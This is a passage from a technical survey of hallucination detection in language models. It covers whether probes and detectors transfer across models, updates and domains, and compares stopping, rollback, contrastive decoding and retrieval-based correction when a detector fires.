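A detector that reads only text can be used on a new generator without changes, but it may have learned the errors and style of the generators it was trained on. Min and colleagues trained TokenHD only on mathematics solutions by GPT-4o-mini, then tested the 8-billion-parameter version on Math-500 solutions from three other generators. It worked well on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen 2.5 7B. But on Gemini 2.0 Flash, its token F1 on faulty solutions was 41.4, compared with 64.6 on GPT-4o-mini. It also flagged 4.1% of the tokens in Gemini's correct solutions, compared with 1.3% in GPT-4o-mini's.

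Min and colleagues attribute the drop to Gemini's solutions differing from the training data. Retraining the detector on a mixture that included Gemini's solutions raised F1 only to 42.5, which suggests that this difference isn't the whole explanation. Gemini's errors may be harder to find. They may also take up fewer tokens per solution, which would lower F1 even if the detector ranked tokens equally well. Comparing the AUC on each generator's text would help to separate these explanations.

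Min and colleagues also tried averaging the weights of separately trained detectors, which takes less compute than retraining. The averaged detector was useless on Gemini's solutions, where it had an F1 of 33.4 and flagged 39% of the tokens in correct solutions.

Itkin tested his recurrent network on each of RAGTruth's six generators after training it on the other five. The average AUC was 0.808, compared with 0.840 when all six were in the training data. He reports this as a 3.8% loss, but the network lost 9% of its advantage over random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was highest on Llama 2 70B (0.829) and lowest on GPT-4 (0.781), and Itkin attributes the GPT-4 result to that model's lower hallucination rate and different kinds of error.

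Some of the network's inputs depend on which model wrote the text. Itkin compared hallucinated and correct tokens in answers to the same query, using entropy from TinyLlama, the small outside model. When the two answers came from different generators, entropy was 0.295 higher on the hallucinated tokens. When they came from the same generator, the difference was 0.090. Much of the apparent hallucination signal therefore came from differences in style between generators, and a detector that relied on entropy alone could mistake an unfamiliar style for an error.

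### Training on another model's labelled answers

Obeso and colleagues trained two probes on Mistral Small 24B, one using Mistral's own labelled answers and the other using labelled answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The AUCs differed by at most 0.02. This is the most useful of their transfer results because the finished probe reads Mistral's hidden states while Mistral writes, so it still adds almost no computation. Someone with a new open model can train a probe on the labelled answers Obeso and colleagues have published instead of paying for new labels.

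The main Llama probes also trained mostly on text from other models, which makes this result less surprising. But training on another model's answers changes the kind of error in the data. Llama will sometimes get a fact wrong that Mistral has learned, whereas Mistral's own confident errors may not conflict with anything it has learned. A probe could be weak on those confident errors without much effect on its overall AUC, so the 0.02 difference doesn't show whether another model's text is as good as a model's own for training a probe to catch them.

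The test also covers only one pair of models. Developers still tend to train a probe for each model, as the Sing Team did for the 29 models in *SingProbe Technical Report*.

### Moving the probe's weights

A probe trained on one model does not work on another without some conversion. Suppose model A represents an invented name with a high value in the first component of its hidden state, and model B uses the second component. A probe that reads the first component will fail on B, even though B holds the same information. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes unchanged between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose hidden states have the same length, and the probes did no better than chance.

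One solution is to learn a translation between the two sets of hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran pairs of models on 12,800 neutral texts made from Wikipedia sentences and fitted a matrix M and a vector c such that

h_A ≈ M h_B + c.

A's probe scores a text by w·h_A. Substituting the approximation gives

w·h_A ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·c,

so Mᵀw is a probe for B, and w·c is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Nobody has to label anything for B.

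Probes for true answers and for positive sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe when moved between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The target models' own probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, so the moved probes still had AUCs of roughly 0.9.

The loss is larger than the AUCs suggest, because near 1, AUC changes little even when the separation between classes changes a lot. Sadeghi and Becker also measured the gap between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations, and the transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of it. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.97 means 92% recall at a 10% false positive rate, and a transferred probe's recall at that rate would be between 67% and 79%.

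Probes that predicted whether a model would fail to answer a question kept even more, 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUC. However, the models declined to answer most of those questions, so the probes were largely predicting refusals, which is a different task from detecting invented answers and probably an easier one.

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a translation for each pair of models. Both models process the same set of anchors, which are 300 example prompts in most of their tests. For each new text, the method joins the hidden states from all of a model's layers into one long vector and measures its angle to each anchor's vector:

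angle = arccos(u·v ÷ (|u| |v|)).

The probe's only input is these 300 angles. If B's hidden states were a rotated copy of A's, the angles would be the same even though every component would change. The method also works when the models have different numbers of layers or hidden-state components. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, measuring the angles would take about 39 million multiplications per token, or 0.5% of the model's own computation.

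The table compares the AUC of an anchor-based probe trained on the target model with that of a probe transferred from another model. Bakker and Louizos chose which probe to transfer by testing the candidates on the other source models, without using labels from the target model.

| Task | Trained on the target | Moved |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, which of two options is correct | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SciQ science questions, which of two options is correct | 0.99 | 0.99 |
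| TruthfulQA, which of two options is correct | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500, will the solution be correct | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| BeaverTails, is the response unsafe | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| MATH-500, with GPT-OSS-20B as the target | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The excellent results on MMLU and SciQ don't necessarily show that error detection transfers between models. The probes predict which option is correct, not whether the model gets it wrong. When a model is usually right, the correct option is usually the one it chose, and a separate test showed that probes for the model's choice transfer almost perfectly. A transferred probe could therefore score well by detecting the model's choice. The failure on TruthfulQA fits this explanation, since it came mainly from Llama 3.2 3B, the least accurate model on that dataset. Probes trained on other models were near chance on Llama 3.2 3B, although a probe trained on that model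 itself did well.

Predicting whether a mathematics solution will be correct is closer to error detection. The moved probes predicted this from the first 128 tokens nearly as well as probes trained on the target model, except on GPT-OSS-20B, where they were almost useless. It was the only model in that test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. That may be the cause, but trivia probes transferred well to the same model. Moving probes also reduced recall at 10% false positives more than it reduced AUC, particularly for TruthfulQA and unsafe responses.

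A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.95 on MMLU when applied to the 70-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.96 for a probe trained on the larger model itself. Developing probes on the smaller model could therefore take much less compute, but a probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one performed near chance.

Neither pair of researchers moved a probe that marks hallucinated words. Both used linear probes, and a LoRA probe would be harder to convert because its adapters fit the weight matrices of one model. Training a new probe on B is safer than moving the weights, since published hallucination labels are available. Moving the weights makes more sense when the labelled text can't leave the organisation that holds it.

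### Keeping a probe after a model update

Fine-tuning can cause a milder version of the same problem, because it changes the hidden states that an existing probe reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained safety-related probes on open models, then retested them unchanged after updating the models. Most probes still worked after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, but fine-tuning often made probes unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for whether a model complies or refuses were fairly stable, so the loss depends heavily on what a probe detects.

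Duan recommends rechecking every probe after fine-tuning, starting with those predicted before deployment to be most at risk. The default repair is to realign the probe without new labels. Bakker and Louizos followed a similar procedure with two Qwen 2.5 models and found that anchor-based probes held up better than ordinary ones. How much performance a hallucination probe loses after fine-tuning is still unknown, although *Features as Rewards* used probes from a base model to check a model fine-tuned from it.

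### Current frontier models

Nearly all public tests of hidden-state transfer use open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Companies don't release the hidden states of their strongest models, so outsiders can't check whether probes work as well on those models as on Llama, or whether a probe trained on one version still works on the next. The companies may have tested both privately.

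Outsiders can test whether an open detector works on a frontier model's text. The size effects suggest that detection will be difficult, since the frontier model will often have learned facts that the detector hasn't. Rarer errors would also lower the detector's precision. A useful experiment would collect long answers from a current frontier model, have people label the entities, and run open detectors of several sizes on the answers. If false alarms on true but obscure facts fell steadily as the detectors grew, a larger detector would be worth the extra compute. Otherwise, the detector would need a source to check against.

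## Whether a detector works on new subjects, tasks and lengths

People will use detectors on subjects and tasks that the training data didn't cover, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether detectors still work there. The probes of Obeso and colleagues did as well on medical answers as on their usual test, while Dubanowska and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and found them little better than guessing on another.

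### Medicine, mathematics and trivia

Obeso and colleagues tested their main Llama probes on three further datasets. The training data didn't include HealthBench, which has medical prompts that call for long answers, or MATH, which has competition problems. About 3,000 of the training answers came from the third dataset, TriviaQA, so its short factual questions aren't a new task for these probes. The table gives the AUC on each dataset, with LongFact, the usual test, for comparison.

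| Test | Best uncertainty measure, 8B | Linear probe, 8B | LoRA probe, 8B | Best uncertainty measure, 70B | Linear probe, 70B | LoRA probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The uncertainty measures got worse on HealthBench, but the probes did not. The LoRA probes' recall at a 10% false positive rate stayed about the same, at 68% for the smaller model and 71% for the larger.

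This is the best evidence that probes transfer to new subjects, but it has two weaknesses. The HealthBench labels came from the same pipeline as the training labels, so a probe that had learned Claude's labelling habits would score higher here too. The subject also isn't entirely new, since the training prompts included topics such as how viruses copy their DNA.

MATH is a bigger change, because a solution has no names or dates to look up. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and these scores separated wrong solutions from right ones, although on the smaller model the linear probe was no better than semantic entropy. Length could explain some of this result, because a longer solution has more chances to contain a high-scoring token, and models may well write more when a problem is too hard for them. Ranking the solutions by length alone would show how much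 of the 0.88 length explains.

### Why trivia is a poor training set for long answers

Obeso and colleagues tested whether linear probes on the smaller Llama could learn to detect hallucinations in long answers from trivia questions alone, which take much less work to label. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 AUC behind probes trained on long answers, however much trivia they added. When tested on trivia, probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind those trained on trivia.

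Obeso and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in the data. One plausible difference is that each trivia answer has only one labelled entity, so a probe can do well by recognising hard questions. Recognising hard questions doesn't help it find the one wrong date in a biography, where every entity answers the same prompt. A probe trained on long answers has to learn to tell true entities from false ones within an answer, and what it learns also works on trivia.

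The LongFact score measures more than that skill, however. It pools entities from 1,000 prompts, so a probe can raise its AUC by giving higher scores to everything in an answer about an obscure subject. Computing the AUC within each answer and then averaging would remove this advantage.

### How a detector can score 0.73 by recognising the task

Dubanowska and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem when they examined ReDeEP, which compares the influence of the source with that of the model's memory, on RAGTruth. The table covers the test responses from the smallest Llama 2 model. (They contain fewer hallucinations than the same model's responses in the dataset as a whole.)

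| Task | Responses | With a hallucination | ReDeEP's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 150 | 123 | 0.40 |
| Answers to questions | 150 | 52 | 0.64 |
| News summaries | 150 | 51 | 0.58 |
| All | 450 | 226 | 0.73 |

ReDeEP's overall score is higher than its score on any single task. This is possible because of how AUC works:

1. **The tasks differ in difficulty.** Most business descriptions contain a hallucination, and most of the other responses don't.
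2. **The task alone is informative.** A rule that flags every business description catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct ones (12%). Its AUC is 0.5 + (0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71.
3. **Most comparisons are between tasks.** AUC compares every hallucinated response with every correct one, which makes 50,624 pairs. In 73% of them, the two responses come from different tasks.
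4. **ReDeEP does well only on those pairs.** The scores in the table imply that it ranks about 80% of the mixed pairs correctly, but only 55% of the pairs from the same task.

A probe could use the same shortcut. The business data is in JSON, a structured format with brackets and field names. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe that recognised this task from a single hidden state with an AUC of 1.0.

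They then trained ordinary linear probes to detect hallucinations within each task. For this Llama model, the AUC was 0.69 on questions, 0.66 on business descriptions and 0.64 on summaries, so there was only a weak hallucination signal apart from the differences between tasks.

### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

That signal didn't carry over to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A linear probe trained and tested on SQuAD had an AUC of 0.69, but one trained on RAGTruth scored 0.51 and ReDeEP scored 0.52. Training only on RAGTruth's questions didn't help, even though they, like SQuAD's, ask a model to answer from a short text. Probes trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth did no better.

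These results show that a probe can fail on a very similar task, but the probes were not strong. Each used only the last token of a response, where evidence of an error in the middle may be weaker. The datasets were also labeled differently, with people marking the errors in RAGTruth and a language model judging the SQuAD answers.

A better design improves detection within each task. The probes in *Grounding Probes* average the hidden states of all the response tokens and were trained on 15,090 responses. Their AUC was 0.86 to 0.88 on business descriptions, 0.86 to 0.87 on questions and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries.

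Those scores pool six generators, though, so a detector could also score well by recognizing which model wrote the text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made errors in just over a quarter of their business descriptions, and the four open models in 84% to 95%. A rule that flags every description by an open model would therefore have an AUC of about 0.82. For answers to questions, response length alone has an AUC of 0.71. The summaries give the clearest evidence of real detection, because the generator rule would reach only about 0.68 there and length is almost useless.

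### Probes that judge whole answers

Failures like the one on SQuAD also occur elsewhere. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict the quality of whole answers, using training data that differed more and more from the test data. They measured how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises when a system discards those with the lowest predicted quality. A score of 1 is the best possible and 0 is chance. The table shows the scores for a probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

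| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training set | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset with the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The probability the model assigned to its answer needs no training data and scored 0.57 on short answers, so it was a better choice than this probe when the subject or task was new. On long answers it scored about zero, so no method in this comparison worked well on unfamiliar long text.

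Part of the collapse on long answers comes from how Stacey and colleagues measured quality. When they used a language model as the judge instead of an automatic consistency score, the probe kept between 24% and 42% of its original performance. Middle layers transferred better than the last layer, and averaging over the response worked better than reading one token. The choice of layer and the use of averaging made little difference on familiar data, so a developer who tests only on such data could easily pick the wrong design.

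Linear probes trained separately on each dataset still worked, so the hidden states contain the information needed to tell good answers from bad ones on new data too. The direction that separates them changes between datasets.

Two of the three long-answer datasets consist of news summaries, where an error is a departure from the article. The long-answer results are therefore weaker evidence about false statements a model makes from memory.

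Detectors show similar losses on short factual questions. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) built CLAP, a probe that reads the hidden states of every layer at the end of an answer and learns which layers to rely on. They tested it on 20 pairs of training and test sets drawn from five sets of factual questions. Depending on the model, its average AUC was 1% to 6% higher than that of a last-layer probe, and between 1.6% lower and 3.6% higher than that of a probe on the single layer that had worked best in training.

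These percentage gains don't show how low the scores can be, since going from 0.50 to 0.53 is also a 6% gain. For the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, CLAP's AUC was 0.82 on trivia, but only 0.57 when the probe trained on trivia was tested on answers about which country a city is in. Joining the layers together did equally well at transferring from trivia to cities. CLAP may be a slightly better probe, but it doesn't solve the transfer problem.

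*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports a smaller loss. Probes trained on TriviaQA scored 5 to 16 percentage points below probes trained on the target data when tested on a set of conversational questions and a set of questions about individual entities. These scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, so the loss isn't directly comparable with a loss in AUC.

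### Hallucination neurons in six domains

A detector that reads individual neurons might transfer better if the same few neurons were active whenever a model hallucinates. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the size of its output weights to measure how strongly it affected the hidden state. They then selected the most informative neurons with a linear classifier that was penalized for the number of neurons it used.

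Researchers trained one classifier in each of six domains and tested each classifier in all six. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.29 across models.

The code domain slightly exaggerates the problem, because the classifiers hardly worked even within that domain (0.585). Without it, the average still drops substantially, from 0.82 within a domain to 0.59 across domains.

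However, several of these tasks have little to do with hallucination. The model judges the sentiment of a sentence in the financial task, whether an action is acceptable in the moral task, and whether a program has a security flaw in the code task. When there are only two or three possible answers and the model gives one too often, that answer is usually wrong. A classifier could then learn to detect which answer the model gave, which would be useless or misleading on other tasks. This could explain why one classifier trained on code had an AUC of 0.21 on moral questions, far worse than guessing, though some of the test sets were also very small.

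Transfer was best between law and science, with an AUC of about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects need structured reasoning, but a simpler possible explanation is that both datasets are multiple-choice tests. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons, the hallucination rate hardly changed, so these neurons correlate with errors but do little to cause them.

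### From mathematics to code

Min and colleagues also tested TokenHD outside mathematics, the only subject in its training data. On physics, general science and finance questions, it clearly beat the untrained model it was built from and also beat GPT-4.1. These questions often involve the same kind of calculation as the training problems. Program code was harder. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter version performed on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, with token F1 on faulty solutions in percent. CodeElo and LiveCodeBench-Lite are sets of programming problems.

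| Training | F1, Math-500 | F1, CodeElo | F1, LiveCodeBench-Lite | Tokens flagged in correct CodeElo solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 64.6 | 49.4 | 41.3 | 1.1% |
| Mathematics and code together | 64.6 | 73.6 | 70.2 | 4.9% |
| Separate detectors with averaged weights | 48.8 | 68.0 | 63.5 | 8.7% |

Adding code to the training data worked well and did not worsen the mathematics results. It also made the detector flag more than four times as many tokens in correct programs, so some of the higher F1 may come from flagging more tokens overall. Averaging the weights of separate detectors made the mathematics results much worse. Mixed training is the better choice for a detector that has to cover both code and mathematics.

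### The threshold has to move too

A threshold chosen on old data may not suit new data, even when the detector still ranks the new tokens reasonably well. Itkin trained his recurrent network on RAGTruth, where 5.6% of tokens are hallucinated, and tested it on PsiloQA, where 53% are. The AUC fell from 0.840 to 0.634, but F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.71. The higher F1 isn't an improvement, because flagging every token in PsiloQA would give an F1 of 0.69.

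A network trained on PsiloQA did better on RAGTruth, with an AUC of 0.744. Itkin attributes this to PsiloQA's denser labels, since its training set has about three times as many hallucinated tokens in fewer examples. PsiloQA may also be a harder test. Training and testing a network on PsiloQA would help separate these explanations.

*HalluScan* (2026) reports the same effect for whole answers. The hallucination rate was 93% on its science questions and 2.5% on its commonsense questions. Thresholds chosen on domains with many hallucinations gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar domains but 0.06 on commonsense, where flagging every answer would give 0.05. A few hundred labelled answers from the new subject are enough to reset a threshold, but they can't fix a detector that often ranks correct answers as more suspect than hallucinated ones.

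### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Probes | Kind of error | What the labels cover | Training data | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | False about the world | Entities | Long answers on many topics, plus trivia | No loss on medical answers |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Unsupported by a source | Spans | One task | Poor |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Unsupported by a source | Whole responses | One dataset | Near chance |
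| Suresh and colleagues | False about the world | Whole responses | One dataset | Near chance on some pairs |
| Stacey and colleagues, long answers | Mostly unsupported by a source | Whole responses | Several datasets | Near chance |

How well a detector works on new subjects and tasks probably depends on the kind of error it looks for. Ferrando and colleagues found that a model may represent an unfamiliar name in much the same way whether it belongs to a film or a basketball player, whereas a departure from a source looks different in a summary and in a restaurant description. But the kind of error can't be the whole explanation, because the probes of Suresh and colleagues also looked for false statements about the world, and some of them failed on new questions.

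Entity labels probably help too, because recognising the task or the difficulty of the question is less useful to a probe when an answer contains both true and false entities. But such labels aren't sufficient either, since CH-Wang and colleagues used span labels and their probes still did poorly on new tasks.

The most likely explanation is that a probe needs both local labels and varied training data. The TokenHD results support the need for varied data, and the near-zero scores on long answers in Stacey and colleagues' tests suggest that variety isn't enough when each label covers a whole answer. But only Obeso and colleagues combined local labels with varied data, and the same labeller marked both their training data and their medical test. Anyone using a probe on a new subject should therefore first check it on labelled answers from that subject.

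### A test that would settle it

The field lacks a single set of long answers from many domains with entity labels from a method that was not used in training. Ten domains, including medicine, law, sport, chemistry and software, would be a reasonable start. The same open models would answer questions in every domain, sometimes from memory and sometimes from a supplied document. People with access to reliable sources would label the entities without seeing Claude's labels or the probes' scores. With 200 false and 800 correct entities per domain, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.90 would be about ±0.03, or somewhat wider because errors cluster within answers.

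Researchers would train probes on nine domains and test them on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. The training labels would come from the web-search pipeline. One probe would learn from the entity labels, and another from a single label per answer, using the same text. Researchers should compare both probes with simple rules based on the domain, the type of entity and the length of the answer. The main result should be the AUC within each answer, because the domain and the prompt are the same throughout an answer and can't improve that score.

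If the entity probe keeps its score in the tenth domain and the whole-answer probe's score drops, the labels explain most of the disagreement. If both keep their scores, varied training data is the more likely explanation. If the entity probe scores well against Claude's labels but much worse against the human ones, a good part of its apparent transfer to medicine was agreement with Claude's labelling.

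## Stopping, rewriting or correcting text when a detector fires

When a detector fires while the model is writing, the system can stop the answer, rewrite the passage, look the fact up, or steer the model towards a different word. The right choice depends largely on how each action affects text that was already correct, because a threshold low enough to catch most errors also causes many false alarms.

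### Stopping at the first suspicious token

Obeso and colleagues tested stopping on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Their system checks the probe's score at every token. If a score passes the threshold, the system stops generating the answer and outputs a reply such as "I don't know".

Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76% of the questions and answered 28% of those correctly. With the probe at a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19% and answered 50% of those correctly. The table gives the results for all five models as answers per 1,000 questions.

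| Model | Correct, no probe | Correct, with probe | Wrong, no probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

The probe removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use. Their judgment seems right for a general assistant, but too pessimistic where errors are dangerous. On the larger Llama model, the system lost 116 correct answers to avoid 454 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a correct one.

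The loss is surprising, because on trivia questions the same model's LoRA probe caught 95% of errors at a 10% false positive rate. But SimpleQA, unlike the trivia test, includes questions that the model gets right only some of the time. Some of the lost correct answers may therefore have been lucky guesses, which a detector arguably should flag.

### Why stopping fails on long answers

A system that stops whenever its detector fires is more likely to stop a correct long answer than a correct one-line answer, because the long answer contains more facts the detector can misjudge. Suppose a long answer has 60 entities, all correct, and the detector wrongly flags each one with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance of no false alarm is 0.9⁶⁰, or 0.2%, so the system would stop almost every such answer.

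| Entities in the answer | Fully correct answers stopped, 10% false positives | Fully correct answers stopped, 1% false positives | All answers stopped by a perfect detector, if 5% of entities are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 40% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 79% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 45% | 95% |

In practice, false alarms probably cluster in answers about obscure subjects, so the system would stop somewhat fewer correct answers than this.

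Raising the threshold helps only at a high price. To stop no more than 10% of correct answers with 60 entities, the false positive rate per entity has to be below 0.18%. If the probe's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.905 implies a recall of about 14% at that rate. (The same assumption gives 72% recall at 10% false positives, which matches the best LongFact result.)

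Stopping an answer whenever the detector fires would work poorly even with a better detector. If 5% of entities are false, a perfect detector would still stop 95% of the long answers, losing dozens of correct details because of about three wrong ones. In long text, the system should change only the flagged passage.

If 6 of 60 entities are false, a probe with 72% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags about 4.3 false entities and 5.4 correct ones. An action that damages correct text could easily add more errors than it removes.

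### Going back and choosing another word

*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a rollback method that corrects mentions of absent objects in image descriptions written by models.

1. **Check the object.** When the model finishes naming an object, a linear classifier reads how much attention each head gives to the image and to the marker at the start of the text, along with three measures of confidence.
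2. **Roll back the cache.** A model keeps the attention vectors of earlier tokens in a key–value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. If the object's score is too high, the system deletes the entries from the object's first token onwards. This restores the state the model was in before it named the object.
3. **Suppress the word.** The system blocks the object's name and its synonyms.
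4. **Resume.** The model continues from the same point with its likeliest remaining word.

The table shows results on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions. The first threshold was set to keep 90% of real objects, and the stricter one 70%. Coverage is the share of objects in the image that the description mentions.

| Model | Absent objects, no rollback | Absent objects, 90% threshold | Absent objects, 70% threshold | Coverage, no rollback | Coverage, 90% threshold | Coverage, 70% threshold |
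|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.8% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 7.4% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 68.4% | 55.6% | 40.4% |
| Shikra 7B | 11.4% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 51.1% | 47.4% | 37.3% |

On LLaVA, the 90% threshold removed over 40% of the false mentions with almost no harm to the descriptions. On Qwen2-VL, it removed more, but the descriptions also left out many real objects. The benefit was smaller on a new set of 4,500 images, where the share of captions naming an object known to be absent fell from 8.9% to 7.9%.

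The results depended heavily on the detector's quality. When triggered by the model's confidence alone, which had an AUC of 0.70, the same rollback procedure increased false mentions on LLaVA from 7.8% to 8.5%. The full detector had an AUC of 0.935.

The method took 1.61 times as long as ordinary decoding. On the new images, 85% of captions needed no rollback, so part of the extra time probably came from reading the attention weights.

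Rollback is harder to apply to a biography written from memory. After going back, a model describing an image can use the picture again, but a model writing from memory has no new evidence. Blocking "31" in Elna Marsk's birth year works if the model's second choice is the correct "34". If the model never learned the year, blocking one guess only produces another.

False alarms are also more harmful when they trigger a change to the text. The imaginary detector in the worked biography wrongly flags "Aarhus", and blocking that name forces the model to name another town or leave the birthplace out. Suppose there are 4.3 correct alarms and 5.4 false ones per answer, and rewriting fixes a third of the correctly flagged errors. Rewriting then reduces the total number of errors only if it turns fewer than about 27% of the wrongly flagged entities into errors.

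### Changing the decoding only at risky moments

Contrastive decoding changes the model's word choice without going back. It runs the model on the original input and on a distorted version, such as a blurred image, that makes hallucination more likely. It then combines the two sets of logits, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

new logit = (1 + α) × original logit − α × distorted logit.

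This lowers the score of words that the model favours even without good visual evidence. But applying it at every token can damage descriptions that were already correct, so *HALMES* (Hu, Lu et al., 2026) applies it only when a small classifier detects abnormal attention in the recent tokens. This method, like the rollback method above, is for image-and-text models.

The selective method was tested with five forms of contrastive decoding. On ordinary photographs, applying each form selectively produced fewer false objects than applying it full-time. The results on AMBER were mixed. With InternVL3.5 8B and one of the five forms, the share of descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 38.7% to 28.0%. With Qwen3-VL 8B, all five selective forms did worse than ordinary decoding on this measure, at between 37% and 40% compared with about 35%.

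The intervention was active at about 70% of decoding steps, so it was not very selective, but its timing does seem to matter. On a sample of 100 photographs, false objects made up 12.3% of mentions with *HALMES*, 13.1% with full-time contrastive decoding and 14.6% with contrastive decoding switched on at random for 70% of steps.

### Rollback in text

Rollback has better support in programming, where tests can confirm an error. In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven text-only models write programs one line at a time. After each line, the system checks the syntax and runs the task's tests. If a check fails, the system returns to the reported error. If the same place fails more than twice in a row, or the report gives no usable location, it returns to the start of the most uncertain statement. It also lowers the probability of repeating the failed continuation.

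With the same token budget, the full system solved a larger share of problems than starting again did, by up to 26 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from going back after a failed check, and using uncertainty to choose where to go back to added less. Entropy and negative log-likelihood were generally the most useful of the eight uncertainty measures.

Token uncertainty doesn't reliably show whether a fact is false, but once an outside check has found an error, it may help to find where the error began. Most prose has no equivalent of a program test. Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, instead use the model's own internal checks to discard and regenerate risky fragments of text. They report substantially fewer hallucinations, but a self-check of this kind can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

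### Looking the fact up

Retrieval can supply facts the model lacks, an approach established by three systems from 2023. FLARE, by Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues, drafts the next sentence and, if the draft contains a low-probability token, searches for evidence and rewrites the sentence. A system by Neeraj Varshney and colleagues uses low probabilities to select doubtful names and phrases, checks them by web search and corrects the sentence before continuing. EVER, by Haoqiang Kang and colleagues, verifies and corrects each sentence before the model writes the next.

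All three correct errors early because the model continues from the text it has already written, including any mistakes. FLARE and the method of Varshney and colleagues reduce the number of searches by skipping tokens to which the model assigns high probability, so they can miss an error like "1931". A hidden-state probe could replace the probability trigger without changing the rest of the procedure, and it would probably identify better places to search in long answers.

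The main advantage of retrieval is that a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary search. In a labelling test by Obeso and colleagues, their web-search labeller rejected 15.8% of correct entities and all the planted errors it extracted. If those rates held for the flags in the example above, checking them would cut the false alarms from 5.4 to about 0.9 and raise the share of correct flags from 44% to over 80%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the probe and the labeller are likely to wrongly flag some of the same entities.

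Checking only the entities that the probe flags would also be faster and cheaper than checking all of them. Labelling every entity took about 45 seconds and cost $0.70 per answer. If time and cost are proportional to the number of entities, checking the ten flagged entities would take about 7 seconds and cost $0.11. However, the system would never check the 28% of errors that the probe misses.

Most later systems correct the text after the model has finished it. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) compares two of them, Chain-of-Verification and RARR. Both write questions about a summary, answer them from the model's knowledge, the news article or a search engine, and rewrite the summary to remove any inconsistencies. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) reports that the rewriting model makes significantly better corrections when the detector flags individual facts instead of whole sentences.

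In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a model answers questions from memory, and the system splits each answer into claims. For each factual claim, it retrieves five passages from the guidelines and records a verdict, a reason and the passage it relied on. It rewrites claims that the guidelines refute and checks the new answer, for up to three rounds. A doctor can use the record to see why each sentence changed. But the system rewrites only refuted claims, so an invented detail could survive if the guidelines don't mention it.

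The opposite policy is to change or remove everything unsupported, which can shorten an answer considerably. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three policies on 916 answers containing 7,926 claims. A verifier marked 3,014 of those claims for repair.

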